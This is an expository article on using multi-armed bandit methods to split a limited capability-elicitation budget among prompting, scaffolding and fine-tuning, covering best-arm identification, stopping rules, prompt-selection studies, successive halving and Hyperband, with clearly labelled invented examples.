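# Dividing a Limited Elicitation Budget Among Prompting, Scaffolding and Fine-Tuning: The Bandit Approach

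## The problem and the bandit model

Capability elicitation means trying to find the best performance a trained language model can give on a task. Developers and government institutes do this before they judge whether a model is dangerous, because a model's score depends a good deal on how it is set up. A model that fails a hacking exercise with one attempt and no tools may pass with a command line and ten attempts. An evaluator who tried only the first setup would report that the model cannot do the exercise.

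The techniques fall into three families. Prompting changes the text that the model receives, for instance by adding worked examples or asking for a plan first. Scaffolding puts a program (the scaffold) around the model to supply tools, memory and a sequence of steps. Fine-tuning trains the model further on material for the task, which changes its weights, the internal numbers that determine its output.

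Not all evaluators use the whole range of elicitation methods. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests new models, and its *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* lists prompts, tools, agent scaffolds, picking the best of several answers, and groups of model instances that criticise one another, but not fine-tuning. Yet *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* reports that simple prompting often fails to bring out everything a model can do, and that fine-tuning on the task is one way to elicit its full capabilities more robustly.

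### What too little effort costs

AISI cites research in which elicitation improved performance about as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) provide more direct evidence in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*. They ran up to 12 models on seven benchmarks and let each attempt use far more tokens (words or pieces of words) than evaluators normally allow. On FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, raising the limit from the usual 1 million tokens to 10 million added 11.7 percentage points on average. On Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-level questions, raising it from 64,000 to 5 million added 11.9 points. On HealthBench, a medical benchmark, a much larger token budget added 0.3 points.

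The exact sizes of the gains should be treated with some caution, because they varied widely from model to model and the FrontierMath sample held only 12 problems, so each was worth more than eight points. McFadyen and colleagues also gave credit for an attempt if any one of its many submissions was correct. The differences between benchmarks are still large enough to matter. Newer models generally scored higher at the large budgets, so a modest token limit can hide more of a new model's ability than of an old one's.

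An older experiment compares the families more directly, though on models now several generations old. METR (2024), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tested versions of GPT-4 on 195 tasks. With the same simple scaffold, the raw pretrained model succeeded on 5% of the tasks and the June 2023 release, which OpenAI had fine-tuned, on 30%. METR then added better prompts, more tools and a second model that picked among eight candidate actions at every step. The score rose to 38%, but the gain was not statistically significant. Two ready-made scaffolds did noticeably worse than METR's simple one on the same model, so effort can also lower a score. The comparison between families depends on how much effort each received, since METR spent only a day or two on prompts for the raw model and warned that more work would probably have narrowed its gap with the fine-tuned release.

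According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), companies that sign the European Union's Code of Practice must use at least state-of-the-art methods that minimise under-elicitation, such as scaffolding, fine-tuning and prompt engineering. The institute also compared what eight developers had reported about their 2025 models. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind described techniques of this kind, and the institute found no mention of them from the other five. The comparison gives no figures for how any developer divided its effort among the three kinds of method. Staff time and compute are limited, so an evaluator has to choose which kind to work on next and when to stop.

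### Arms, pulls and rewards

The multi-armed bandit is a mathematical model of repeated choice among options of unknown quality. It is named after slot machines, or "one-armed bandits". A gambler facing a row of them does not know which pays best and learns about a machine only by playing it. In the model, each option is called an arm. Pulling an arm means spending one unit of effort on it and observing a score, called the reward. In elicitation, an arm might be a single prompt, one configuration of a scaffold, or a whole family of techniques.

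*A Component-Based Survey of Interactions Between Large Language Models and Multi-Armed Bandits* (Chen, Lv and Xie, 2026) describes the central difficulty as balancing exploration, trying arms whose value is uncertain, against exploitation, returning to arms that have done well. An evaluator who only explores spreads the budget over techniques that will never be useful, while one who only exploits may settle on a decent prompt in the first hour and never discover that a better scaffold would have doubled the score. Bandit researchers measure the loss as regret, the gap between a method's result and what someone who already knew the value of each arm would have obtained.

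The textbook version makes the strong assumption that every pull of an arm is an independent draw from the same unknown distribution. *Fixed Budget is No Harder Than Fixed Confidence in Best-Arm Identification* (Balagopalan, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses this formulation. A fixed prompt comes close to meeting this assumption if each pull runs it on a freshly drawn batch of tasks, but a technique family such as scaffolding does not, because the tenth day of work on a scaffold builds on the previous nine.

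Bandit methods are already used within individual families. *Multi-Armed Bandits Meet Large Language Models* (Bouneffouf and Feraud, 2025) surveys systems that treat alternative prompts as arms, and others that choose training data or training settings during fine-tuning. No published capability evaluation appears to use a bandit rule to divide its effort across all three families. The argument for doing so therefore rests largely on methods and results from machine learning, where practitioners have long had to decide which of many unfinished experiments should get more compute.

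### Three aims

Two evaluators with the same arms and budget can have different goals. In what follows, $T$ is the number of pulls, $I_t$ is the arm pulled at step $t$, $r_{i,t}$ is the reward from arm $i$ at step $t$, and $i^*$ is the arm with the highest average reward.

The classical aim is the highest total reward:

$$\text{maximise}\quad \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_{I_t,t}\Big]$$

Here $\mathbb{E}$ is the expected value, the average over many repetitions. This aim suits a website testing two headlines, because every reader who sees the worse headline is a loss.

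Best-arm identification is the problem of naming the best arm at the end, whatever was earned on the way. If $\hat{J}$ is the arm that the method finally names, the aim is:

$$\text{minimise}\quad \mathbb{P}(\hat{J} \neq i^*)$$

The third aim is the highest single reward, which researchers study as the max K-armed bandit:

$$\text{maximise}\quad \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{t \le T} r_{I_t,t}\Big]$$

*Put CASH on Bandits* (Rezaei Balef, Vernade and Eggensperger, 2025) gives the matching definition of regret. It is the expected highest reward from spending all $T$ pulls on the most suitable arm, minus the expected highest reward from the method's own pulls.

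The choice that earns the most total reward can differ from the one most likely to find the best single prompt. As an invented example, suppose each pull means writing and scoring one new prompt. Prompts in style A always score 50. Nine in ten prompts in style B score 30, and the tenth scores 90. Ten pulls of A earn 500 points and ten pulls of B earn about 360, so A has the higher total and average reward. But only B can produce a prompt that scores 90, and ten pulls of it have a 65% chance of producing at least one.

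The total reward hardly matters to an evaluator, because a bad prompt uses up some effort but harms nobody and is not averaged into the final assessment. The highest single reward matters because the safety question is what the model can do at its best, and someone who misuses the model will keep the one prompt that works. Best-arm identification matters when the evaluator must commit to one option, such as which configuration to use in the final test or which family the team should spend its time on for the next model.

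These last two aims can conflict, as they do in the invented case. Rezaei Balef and colleagues studied how to choose between families of machine-learning algorithms that each need tuning, and they consider best-arm identification by average reward a poor fit for that problem. The goal there is to find the family with the best achievable performance, which may not be the one with the highest average. In one of their examples, the algorithm LightGBM overtakes its rival CatBoost after enough tuning. Elicitation looks similar, since most prompts people try are mediocre and the aim is to find the best one, whatever their average.

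If scores are noisy, the highest of fifty is partly luck. Evaluators therefore improve the elicitation on a development set of tasks and use a separate test set only to report the final score. The test set helps show how much of the highest development score was due to luck.

### Fixed budget and fixed confidence

Best-arm identification has two settings. With a fixed budget, the evaluator has $B$ pulls and tries to minimize the chance of naming the wrong arm. With fixed confidence, the evaluator chooses an acceptable chance of error $\delta$, say 5%, and keeps pulling until the method can guarantee $\mathbb{P}(\hat{J} \neq i^*) \le \delta$, aiming to use as few pulls as possible. *Tight (Lower) Bounds for the Fixed Budget Best Arm Identification Bandit Problem* (2016) describes fixed confidence as a problem of when to stop and fixed budget as one of how to allocate resources.

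A guarantee for a fixed budget typically has an exponential form. Balagopalan and colleagues give the example of an algorithm called Successive Rejects, whose chance of error with $K$ arms is at most

$$K^2 \exp(-B/H)$$

where $H$ measures how hard the particular problem is and grows as the arms get closer together. Each additional $2.3H$ pulls divides this bound by ten. The evaluator does not know $H$ in advance, though, and so cannot read off the actual risk of error from the budget alone.

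An evaluator with a release date three weeks away is in the fixed-budget setting. An evaluator who wants to know whether the team has tried enough needs a stopping rule, which is a condition stated in advance that ends the search. The fixed-confidence setting provides one, but the method must also certify its answer, which can take extra pulls. Researchers have disagreed about which setting is harder. *On Best-Arm Identification with a Fixed Budget in Non-Parametric Multi-Armed Bandits* (2022) reports that people generally considered the fixed-budget problem harder, and that nobody had found an optimal strategy for it even in simple cases.

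Balagopalan and colleagues have since proved that a fixed budget is no harder than fixed confidence, apart from logarithmic factors. Their proof gives a procedure that divides the budget into equal stages and runs a fixed-confidence method in the first stage with an extremely strict error level. If the method has not finished when the stage's share runs out, the procedure abandons that run and starts again with a looser level. It accepts the first answer that the method certifies. A team with a good fixed-confidence method can therefore also use it under a fixed budget, though this takes moderately more budget. The proof does not show how to turn a fixed-budget method into a fixed-confidence one, since a team that has used up its budget has an answer but no certificate.

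### What one unit of effort is

The model described so far counts the budget in pulls, but the time a pull takes differs among the three families. Testing a new prompt may take minutes, while a fine-tuning pipeline needs data, training code and a lot of debugging, and may take weeks to produce a model worth scoring. In METR's experiment, example-based prompts for the raw model took a day or two of work, while training the model that picked the agent's next step took 8,947 human ratings of actions. If one prompt and one fine-tuned model each count as a single pull, a budget of 30 pulls could take anywhere from an afternoon to most of a year.

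One remedy is to define the unit by the resources it uses, for example one engineer's working day plus a set amount of compute. In one unit of prompting, the engineer tries as many prompts as fit into the day and records the best score so far. In one unit of fine-tuning, the engineer moves the pipeline forward by a day. This makes the families comparable, but an early unit of fine-tuning may bring no visible gain because the first days go into preparation. The evaluator also has to set an exchange rate between staff time and compute beforehand, and this rate will differ greatly between organisations depending on which resource is scarcer.

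The other remedy is to leave the pulls unequal and deduct from the budget what each one uses. The literature on such bandits includes *Cost Aware Best Arm Identification* (2024) and goes back at least to 2013 work on budget limits with variable costs. This remedy helps most when the team knows in advance how much each pull will use, which is rarely true of a training pipeline that nobody on the team has built before.

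Scoring a technique also uses part of the budget. When tasks are hard and attempts are long, even the technique that is quickest to devise may take a lot of compute to test. A prompt takes minutes to write, but McFadyen and colleagues allowed up to 5 million tokens for each attempt at each of 100 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, so a single pass over those questions could use 500 million tokens.

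### The running example

The following numbers are invented. An evaluator has 30 equal units of effort to divide among the three families. The table gives each family's best development-set score, out of 100, after a given number of units of effort on it. No family improves after its tenth unit.

| Units spent on the family | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
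| Prompting | 30 | 36 | 39 | 40 | 41 | 41 | 41 | 41 | 41 | 41 |
| Scaffolding | 24 | 32 | 38 | 43 | 47 | 50 | 52 | 53 | 54 | 54 |
| Fine-tuning | 10 | 10 | 11 | 12 | 30 | 48 | 58 | 62 | 64 | 65 |

The evaluator sees an entry only after spending budget on it. The example is a hard case for anyone who judges by early results, and in practice fine-tuning may not start slowly or end up best. The example also leaves out noise and combinations of methods, although real evaluators often run a fine-tuned model inside a scaffold with a carefully written prompt.

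The simplest plan is to give each method 10 units. Prompting then scores 41, scaffolding 54 and fine-tuning 65, so the best score is 65. No other division of the budget can beat that, because 65 is the highest number in the table.

Early on, however, fine-tuning scores lowest. After one unit each, prompting leads with 30 and fine-tuning has 10. After four units each, scaffolding leads with 43 and fine-tuning has 12. Fine-tuning passes prompting only at the sixth unit and scaffolding at the seventh. An evaluator who gave each family four units, dropped fine-tuning for its low score and spent the remaining 18 units on the other two would finish with 54, which is 11 points below the equal split. Any method that discards weak arms early runs this risk, including successive halving, which repeatedly drops the worse half of the arms.

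The choice of aim also matters here. If an evaluator put 10 units into one family and added up the scores after each unit, scaffolding would total 447, prompting 391 and fine-tuning 370, even though fine-tuning has the highest final score.

The equal split does so well because 30 units are just enough to take every family to the point where it stops improving. A better method could save effort but not raise the score. An evaluator who already knew the table would put 10 units into fine-tuning and leave the other 20 unspent. With a budget of 15 units, an equal split of five each reaches 47, while the same informed evaluator still gets 65. Bandit methods help most when the budget is too small to try every family properly, which is also when an evaluator has to rely mostly on early scores.

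### The best listed technique and the ceiling

In the running example, fine-tuning reaches the highest score of the three listed families, 65. The ceiling is the best score that any technique, tried or untried, could get from the model on the task, and the table does not contain it. All three rows are flat by the tenth unit, but a flat row only means that more of the same work has stopped helping.

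On HealthBench, all six models that McFadyen and colleagues tested levelled off within the usual 16,000 tokens. When the models could submit more than one answer, however, the share of attempts that passed a mark set at the median score rose by 14 points over the first submission. An evaluator who allowed one submission and tracked only the token count would have underestimated what the models could do. The gain depends on counting each attempt's best submission, and the models often followed a good answer with a worse one. On two other benchmarks, one of terminal tasks and one of hacking exercises, every model was still improving when it reached the token limit. McFadyen and colleagues therefore present their results as a lower bound on what simple methods can elicit.

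Someone may also find the missing technique much later. *The Elicitation Game* reports many cases in which people drew hidden abilities out of a model, sometimes long after its release. METR (2024) acknowledges in its guidelines for evaluators that it is hard to set an upper limit on what clever prompting and tooling might achieve.

Finding the best listed technique is therefore a separate problem from finding how close the best score is to the ceiling. Pulling the listed arms can solve the first problem, and a fixed-confidence method can attach an error rate to the answer. For the second, the evaluator needs a reason to believe that untried techniques would add little, and pulling the listed arms does not provide one by itself. After spending all 30 units in the running example, the evaluator knows that 65 is the best score from the three families, but the results in the table are consistent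 with a ceiling of either 66 or 95.

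## Choosing the best prompt from a list

The bandit model fits elicitation best when an evaluator already has a list of prompts and wants to find the best one. Each prompt is an arm. A pull runs the model once with that prompt on a randomly drawn task, and the reward is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. Each prompt's success rate stays fixed, as the textbook version assumes, and every run costs about the same, so the budget can be measured in pulls.

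### How many runs separate two prompts

Suppose prompt A has a higher success rate than prompt B, and call the gap $\Delta$. The evaluator runs both on the same $n$ random tasks and keeps the one with more successes. On each task, A's result minus B's is 1, 0 or −1, and the average of these differences should be close to $\Delta$. The evaluator can pick the wrong prompt only if the average falls to zero or below. Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average of independent bounded values is likely to stray from its expected value, gives

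$$\mathbb{P}(\text{wrong choice}) \le \exp(-n\Delta^2/2)$$

Setting the right-hand side equal to the acceptable error $\delta$ and solving for $n$ gives

$$n = \frac{2\ln(1/\delta)}{\Delta^2}$$

Choosing the best prompt at 5% error takes about 2,400 runs of each prompt if the gap is 5 percentage points, and about 150 if it is 20 points. Halving the gap quadruples the number of runs, while reducing the error from 5% to 1% increases it by only about 50%.

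These figures are cautious because Hoeffding's inequality allows for the worst possible spread of results. If the evaluator draws separate tasks for the two prompts and both succeed about half the time, the usual normal approximation gives about 540 runs of each prompt for the 5-point gap. That is still a lot when a single run can use millions of tokens.

Testing every prompt equally becomes less efficient as the list grows. With 30 prompts, there are 29 that could score higher than the best one by luck. Suppose all 29 trail by 5 points and the evaluator divides the 5% error probability among them. By Hoeffding's inequality, the evaluator would then need about 5,100 runs of each prompt, or 153,000 in total. On a real list, many prompts would look hopeless after a few dozen runs, and further runs on them would be wasted. Bandit methods use those runs on the prompts that could still be the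 best.

### Selection with a fixed budget

Shi, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Prompt Optimization Through the Lens of Best Arm Identification*, systematically linked prompt selection to best-arm identification. Earlier work had concentrated on generating candidate prompts, and often tested every candidate on the whole development set. A few researchers had used bandit methods, but these were designed to maximise the total reward collected during testing. Shi and colleagues argue that only the final choice matters, so their framework, TRIPLE, uses methods for best-arm identification with a fixed budget.

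They tried two such methods, sequential halving and continuous rejection. Sequential halving, a form of successive halving, drops prompts only at the end of each of several equal phases, while continuous rejection can drop a prompt after any run. With 30 prompts and 150 runs on GPT-3.5, the prompts these methods chose scored on average 15% and 12% higher, in relative terms, than those chosen by equal testing. On Llama 2, the relative gains were 15% and 16%. The two methods beat UCB, a standard bandit method that pursues total reward, by only 3% to 7%, so most of the benefit came from using earlier results to decide which prompts to test, rather than from pursuing exactly the right goal.

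A budget of 150 runs allows five per prompt, which is too few to reliably identify the best prompt. With five runs each, Hoeffding's inequality guarantees only that the chance of misranking two prompts 20 points apart is at most about 90%. TRIPLE probably succeeds at this budget by eliminating bad prompts, and often ends with a good prompt that is not the best. Its advantage shrinks as the budget grows. At ten runs per prompt, continuous rejection was 9.7% ahead of equal testing, but at 30, all the methods did about equally well.

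The main results come from 12 of the 47 tasks that Shi and colleagues tried. They left out tasks on which every prompt did very badly or almost perfectly, where the choice of prompt hardly matters. The models are also several generations old, and prompts may differ less in quality with newer models.

When Shi and colleagues added continuous rejection to APE, a program that generates prompts and tests them equally, GPT-3.5's average score rose on all 12 tasks, by 1 to 24 points. Making the same change to APO, which already used UCB, raised scores on nine tasks and lowered them slightly on two.

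### Letting similar prompts share results

If a list has more prompts than the budget allows runs, some prompts never get tested. TRIPLE handles this with embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent texts so that similar texts get similar numbers. One variant clusters the prompts by their embeddings, then uses part of the budget to find the best cluster and the rest to find the best prompt in it. Another fits a model that predicts a prompt's score from its embedding, and drops prompts based on the predictions.

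With 150 prompts and 100 runs, these variants scored on average 16% to 45% higher than two earlier methods that also used embeddings. They work when similarly worded prompts perform similarly, as Shi and colleagues observed in their clusters. The danger for capability elicitation is that they may discard a poor cluster before anyone has run an unusual prompt in it that works far better than its neighbours.

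An evaluation can share information across tasks as well as across prompts. In *On Speeding Up Language Model Evaluation*, Zhou, Belardi and colleagues (2024) treat the results as a table with a row for each prompt or model and a column for each test question. Testing 205 prompts on 784 grade-school mathematics questions with the small model Mistral-7B would fill 160,720 cells and take 78 hours on a graphics processor. They wanted to find the best row while filling as few cells as possible.

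Their simpler algorithm, UCB-E, is a version of UCB (upper confidence bound) for best-arm identification. It gives each prompt $i$ an index,

$$B_i = \hat{\mu}_i + \sqrt{a/n_i}$$

where $\hat{\mu}_i$ is the prompt's average score so far, $n_i$ is the number of questions it has answered, and $a$ sets how strongly the method favours uncertain prompts. The next run goes to the prompt with the highest index, on a random question that it has not yet answered. Suppose $a = 1$, one prompt has 60 successes in 100 runs and another has 1 in 4. Their indices are 0.70 and 0.75, so the weaker-looking prompt runs next. If it fails, its index falls to about 0.65 and the method returns to the leader. A bad prompt thus gets a few chances to recover from an unlucky start, but not hundreds.

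The second algorithm adds low-rank matrix completion, which estimates the empty cells from the filled ones. If two questions have nearly always produced the same result, a prompt's result on one predicts its result on the other. The algorithm first fills a random 5% of the table. It then fits 64 slightly different completions and measures the uncertainty of each cell by how much they differ there. UCB chooses a row, and the algorithm evaluates the cell in that row where the completions differ most.

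Zhou and colleagues report that their approach can find the best performer with 5% to 15% of the usual resources. On one comparison of 153 language models, both algorithms found a winner in every trial after filling 8% of the table, while methods that chose cells without using earlier results needed 80% to 90%. Depending on the measure, a winner was any model within a small margin of the best, or any model that a statistical test could not distinguish from it.

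Prompts were harder to separate than models because prompts given to one model tend to score alike. Zhou and colleagues measure difficulty by $H_1$, the sum of $1/\Delta^2$ over all rivals of the best row, which was 4,462 for the 153 models and 107,445 for the 205 mathematics prompts. On the hardest set, reaching perfect precision required filling in more than 20% of the table. Matrix completion helped most on these hard sets, where it reduced the amount to fill in by roughly another tenth of the table, while plain UCB-E did slightly better on the easy ones.

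The savings are experimental results and do not follow from the theory. UCB-E has a guarantee that its chance of error with $m$ rows and $T$ runs is at most

$$2Tm\exp\left(-\frac{T-m}{18H_1}\right)$$

if the user sets $a$ from $H_1$, which nobody knows beforehand. For the mathematics prompts, this bound is far above 1 even when $T$ covers the whole table and the best row is known exactly. An evaluator can take from Zhou and colleagues that the method is likely to save a lot of runs, but cannot attach a useful error rate to its choice.

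### Choosing among prompting strategies

An arm can also be a strategy for improving prompts. *Bandit-Based Prompt Design Strategy Selection Improves Prompt Optimizers* (Ashizawa, Hirose and colleagues, 2025) uses 11 common strategies as arms, such as asking for step-by-step reasoning, giving the model an expert role, telling it to reread the question, or shortening the prompt. A twelfth arm leaves the prompt alone, since any strategy can make a given prompt worse. The method, OPTS, works inside EvoPrompt, a program that uses a language model to combine and alter existing prompts and then keeps the better ones.

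OPTS chooses the strategy by Thompson sampling. It keeps a probability distribution over each arm's success rate, which is wide at first and narrows as results come in. At each step it draws one random value from each distribution and pulls the arm with the highest draw. An arm with one success in two pulls will sometimes produce a high draw and get another chance, while an arm with five successes in a hundred almost never will. A pull rewrites a new prompt according to the chosen strategy and tests it on 50 development tasks. The reward is 1 if the prompt beats all its parent prompts, and 0 otherwise.

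Ashizawa and colleagues ran this on the 27 tasks of BIG-Bench Hard, a set of reasoning problems, with Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The table gives average test accuracy in percent for two versions of EvoPrompt that combine prompts differently.

| How the strategy is chosen | Differential evolution | Genetic algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| No strategies (EvoPrompt alone) | 48.43 | 48.40 |
| A language model chooses | 52.87 | 51.34 |
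| At random, all arms equally likely | 53.87 | 52.89 |
| Thompson sampling | 55.67 | 53.48 |

Most of the gain came from having the strategies at all. Choosing among them at random accounts for 5.4 of the 7.2 points in the differential evolution column and 4.5 of the 5.1 in the other. Thompson sampling added the remaining 1.8 and 0.6 points, and with only three trials per task the smaller difference could easily be chance. Letting the language model choose worked less well than choosing at random, so an evaluator should be wary of asking a model which technique to try next.

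Ashizawa and colleagues tested three tasks on GPT-4o mini. Differential evolution raised accuracy on one logic task from 2.67% to 52.33%, but raised it by about a point or less on the other two. The logic questions have five answer options, so random guessing would score about 20%. The low starting score therefore probably reflects answers in a format that the scoring program did not recognise, and a prompt that fixed the format would account for part of the gain. Bad formatting can hide a capability completely, and it is one of the easiest kinds of under-elicitation to correct.

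OPTS fits the bandit model less well than a fixed list does. As the prompts improve, beating the parents gets harder, so a strategy's success rate is likely to fall over time. The reward also doesn't depend on the size of an improvement, which favours a strategy that often adds a point over one that occasionally adds twenty. Ashizawa and colleagues acknowledge that a different reward might work better.

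### More than one objective

An evaluator may want the prompt with the highest success rate among those that keep answers below a certain length, perhaps because long answers cost too much at scale. Li, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Multi-Objective Prompt Optimization via Pure-Exploration Bandits*, extend best-arm identification to such problems. Their method still eliminates prompts in rounds, but it first ranks the prompts that appear to meet the constraint, by their main score, and then those that appear to miss it, starting with the nearest misses.

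Li and colleagues tested up to 100 prompts for summarising news articles, scoring each summary on its overlap with a reference text and on its brevity. With enough runs per prompt, the bandit methods reached more than 80% of the best permitted prompt's score in one setting and more than 90% in another, while testing every prompt equally often reached 20% to 50%. Part of this gap comes from the scoring, which gave a chosen prompt zero if it missed the brevity target by more than a tenth.

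An evaluator who does not want to set a limit in advance can look for the Pareto set instead. A prompt belongs to this set if no other prompt is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. With eight to ten runs per prompt, the bandit methods recovered about 90% of the trade-offs in the true set, by a standard measure, while equal testing recovered somewhat over 80%. The bandit methods have a smaller advantage here because they have to find several good prompts instead of one.

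### When to stop testing

All these methods use up a given budget. Garivier and Kaufmann (2016), in *Optimal Best Arm Identification with Fixed Confidence*, instead analyse a rule that stops once the evidence is strong enough, which can be applied to a list of $K$ prompts.

1. Run every prompt a few times, and call the one with the highest observed success rate the leader.
2. Compare the leader $a$ with each rival $b$ by calculating
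$$Z_{a,b} = n_a\, d(\hat{\mu}_a, \bar{\mu}) + n_b\, d(\hat{\mu}_b, \bar{\mu})$$
where $\bar{\mu}$ is the success rate of the two prompts' runs taken together and $d(x,y) = x\ln\frac{x}{y} + (1-x)\ln\frac{1-x}{1-y}$. This number measures how much better two separate success rates explain the results than one shared rate does.
3. Take the smallest of these numbers, which belongs to the rival that is hardest to rule out.
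4. If it exceeds a threshold, stop and name the leader. Otherwise run another prompt and go back to the comparison.

With two prompts and $t$ runs in total, the threshold can be $\ln(2t/\delta)$, as in *Learning the distribution with largest mean* (Kaufmann and Garivier, 2017). With $K$ prompts, dividing the permitted error equally among the best prompt's $K-1$ rivals gives $\ln(2t(K-1)/\delta)$. The threshold rises with $t$ because the evaluator checks the results after every run, and each check is another chance to be misled by luck. The sample sizes from Hoeffding's inequality hold only if the evaluator fixes them in advance and does not stop early when one prompt appears to be ahead.

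The next table compares the two approaches for two prompts at 5% error. The last column assumes that both prompts get the same number of runs and that the observed success rates match the true rates.

| Success rates | Runs of each, fixed in advance for the true gap | Runs of each under the stopping rule |
|---|---|---|
| 90% and 50% | 38 | 40 |
| 70% and 50% | 150 | 235 |
| 52.5% and 47.5% | 2,400 | 5,200 |

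The stopping rule needs more runs in each row, but the evaluator does not have to know the gap in advance. If the real gap were 40 points, an evaluator who had planned for a 5-point gap would still run each prompt 2,400 times, while the rule would stop after about 40 runs of each.

Garivier and Kaufmann also prove the minimum number of runs that any method with such a guarantee needs on average. For success rates of 70% and 50%, the minimum at 5% error is about 126 runs in total, compared with 470 in the table. Their full method, Track-and-Stop, approaches the minimum only as the permitted error becomes very small. It estimates the best division of runs from the results so far and follows it, but also gives every prompt some runs regardless, so that an unlucky start cannot permanently exclude one. For success rates of 50%, 10% and 2%, the best division gives the most runs to the second-best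 prompt, with about 42%, compared with 39% for the best and 19% for the third.

*Improving the Expected Improvement Algorithm* (2017) gives a simpler way of choosing runs that can be used with the same stopping rule. It needs at most twice the optimal number of runs, again in the limit of very small error.

### What the guarantee covers

The rule assumes that one prompt is strictly best. If two prompts tie for best, it may run forever, and if the top two are half a point apart, it will use very many runs to settle a difference that hardly matters. The evaluator should accept any prompt within a set tolerance of the best, say 2 points.

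The 5% error rate applies to tasks like those sampled. METR's experiment used 195 tasks. If an evaluator ran two prompts once on each of that many tasks, Hoeffding's inequality could separate the prompts only if their scores differed by at least about 18 points. Running the same tasks again reduces the noise from the model's random choices but cannot show how the prompts would do on other tasks. The evaluator would also need to repeat the test after any update to the model.

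The guarantee covers only which of the 30 prompts is best, not its success rate, so a reported capability still needs to be measured on the separate test set. A thirty-first prompt may score twice as high if it includes a piece of advice that the other 30 omit.

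## Successive halving and Hyperband in hyperparameter tuning

Unlike a fixed prompt, a fine-tuned model or a scaffold improves as work on it continues, so its early score can be a poor guide to its final one. Machine-learning engineers face the same difficulty with hyperparameters, the settings of a training run that training does not change. One example is the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights. Some configurations produce much better models than others, but an engineer can rarely train more than a few to the end. Successive halving and Hyperband train many configurations briefly and continue only with those that look best.

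### Successive halving

The method starts with $n$ arms and a budget $B$.

1. Divide the budget equally among $\lceil\log_2 n\rceil$ rounds, which is the number of halvings that reduces $n$ arms to one.
2. In each round, share that round's budget equally among the arms still in the running.
3. Rank those arms by their latest score and drop the worse half.
4. When one arm is left, name it as the best.

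With 16 arms and 64 units, successive halving runs four rounds of 16 units each. All 16 arms get one unit, the best eight get two more, the best four get another four, and the last two get another eight. Each finalist has then received 15 units, whereas an equal split would have given every arm four.

Karnin, Koren and Somekh (2013), in *Almost Optimal Exploration in Multi-Armed Bandits*, studied the standard problem of independent random draws, where the average of $t$ draws approaches the arm's true mean at a known rate, roughly $1/\sqrt{t}$. The loss of a training run, a measure of error on held-out data, has no such known rate. It depends on all earlier training and may fall quickly, slowly or in jumps.

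Jamieson and Talwalkar (2015), in *Non-stochastic Best Arm Identification and Hyperparameter Optimization*, kept the algorithm but dropped the assumption of random rewards. An arm is now one configuration, and a pull is a fixed number of training steps. They require only that each arm's loss converges to a final value and that its path does not depend on which arms the method pulls. In a later talk about the paper, Jamieson and Talwalkar (2026) trace the idea to a colleague, Evan Sparks, who had noticed that early training loss predicted the final result surprisingly well. Sparks was already discarding half of his configurations at regular intervals, and Jamieson and Talwalkar wanted to know whether they could prove anything about the practice.

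### How large a budget is enough

Number the arms from best to worst, and let $\Delta_i$ be the gap between the final loss of arm $i$ and that of the best arm. Let $\gamma^{-1}(x)$ be the number of pulls after which no arm's loss is ever more than $x$ away from its final value. Once both the best arm and arm $i$ are within half the gap of their final values, they must be in the right order. Jamieson and Talwalkar prove that successive halving returns the best arm if the budget exceeds

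$$2\lceil\log_2 n\rceil \max_{i\ge 2}\; i\left(1+\gamma^{-1}\!\left(\frac{\Delta_i}{2}\right)\right)$$

The budget grows when the arms' final values are close together and when their curves take long to settle. The arms closest to the best one need the most pulls, but their $i$ is small because few arms remain by the time the method has to distinguish them.

Equal allocation has to give every arm as many pulls as it takes to separate the best arm from its closest rival. A budget of $n\,\gamma^{-1}(\Delta_2/2)$ is sufficient, and for some sets of curves it is also necessary. Jamieson and Talwalkar consider a case where the final losses are evenly spaced and the curves converge at a rate of about $1/t$. The required budgets are then roughly in the ratio of $4n\log_2 n$ for successive halving to $n^2$ for equal allocation. With 100 arms, that is about 2,700 to 10,000. With 16 arms the budgets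 are equal, and with three the formula gives equal allocation the smaller budget. Successive halving is therefore mainly useful for choosing among many more options than three technique families.

Successive halving also requires less scoring. It scores arms only at the end of each round, about $2n$ times in total for $n$ arms regardless of the budget, while many other bandit methods need a new score after every pull. In an experiment with ten configurations of a simple regression model, two of those other methods needed the fewest training steps, but successive halving was among the fastest in elapsed time because it spent little time scoring. With 100 configurations of a more complex classifier, it reached the same low error more than ten times faster than equal allocation. An evaluator whose tasks take millions of tokens per attempt has a similar reason to score rarely.

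### Many candidates or long trials

Successive halving does not specify how many configurations to start with. A budget of 405 units could cover 81 configurations with an average of five units each, or five configurations with 81 each. Many short trials are better if bad configurations can be identified early, but a few long trials are safer if good configurations are slow to improve. The engineer does not know beforehand which is the case.

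Li, Jamieson and colleagues (2018), in *Hyperband*, avoid the choice by running successive halving several times with different starting numbers. They call each run a bracket. The user sets $R$, the most that any one configuration may receive, and $\eta$, which determines how many survive, since each round keeps the best $1/\eta$ of the configurations. The brackets carry numbers from $s_{\max}=\lfloor\log_\eta R\rfloor$ down to 0. Bracket $s$ starts with

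$$n=\left\lceil \frac{(s_{\max}+1)\,\eta^s}{s+1}\right\rceil \quad\text{configurations, giving each}\quad r=R\,\eta^{-s}\ \text{units}$$

and multiplies the allowance by $\eta$ after every cut. With $R=81$ and $\eta=3$ there are five brackets. Each cell below gives the number of configurations and the total training each has received by the end of that round.

| Bracket | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
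|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $s=4$ | 81 × 1 | 27 × 3 | 9 × 9 | 3 × 27 | 1 × 81 |
| $s=3$ | 34 × 3 | 11 × 9 | 3 × 27 | 1 × 81 | |
| $s=2$ | 15 × 9 | 5 × 27 | 1 × 81 | | |
| $s=1$ | 8 × 27 | 2 × 81 | | | |
| $s=0$ | 5 × 81 | | | | |

These numbers follow from the published formula. Li and colleagues' table instead lists 81, 27, 9, 6 and 5 starting configurations, apparently because their code rounds down at an earlier step.

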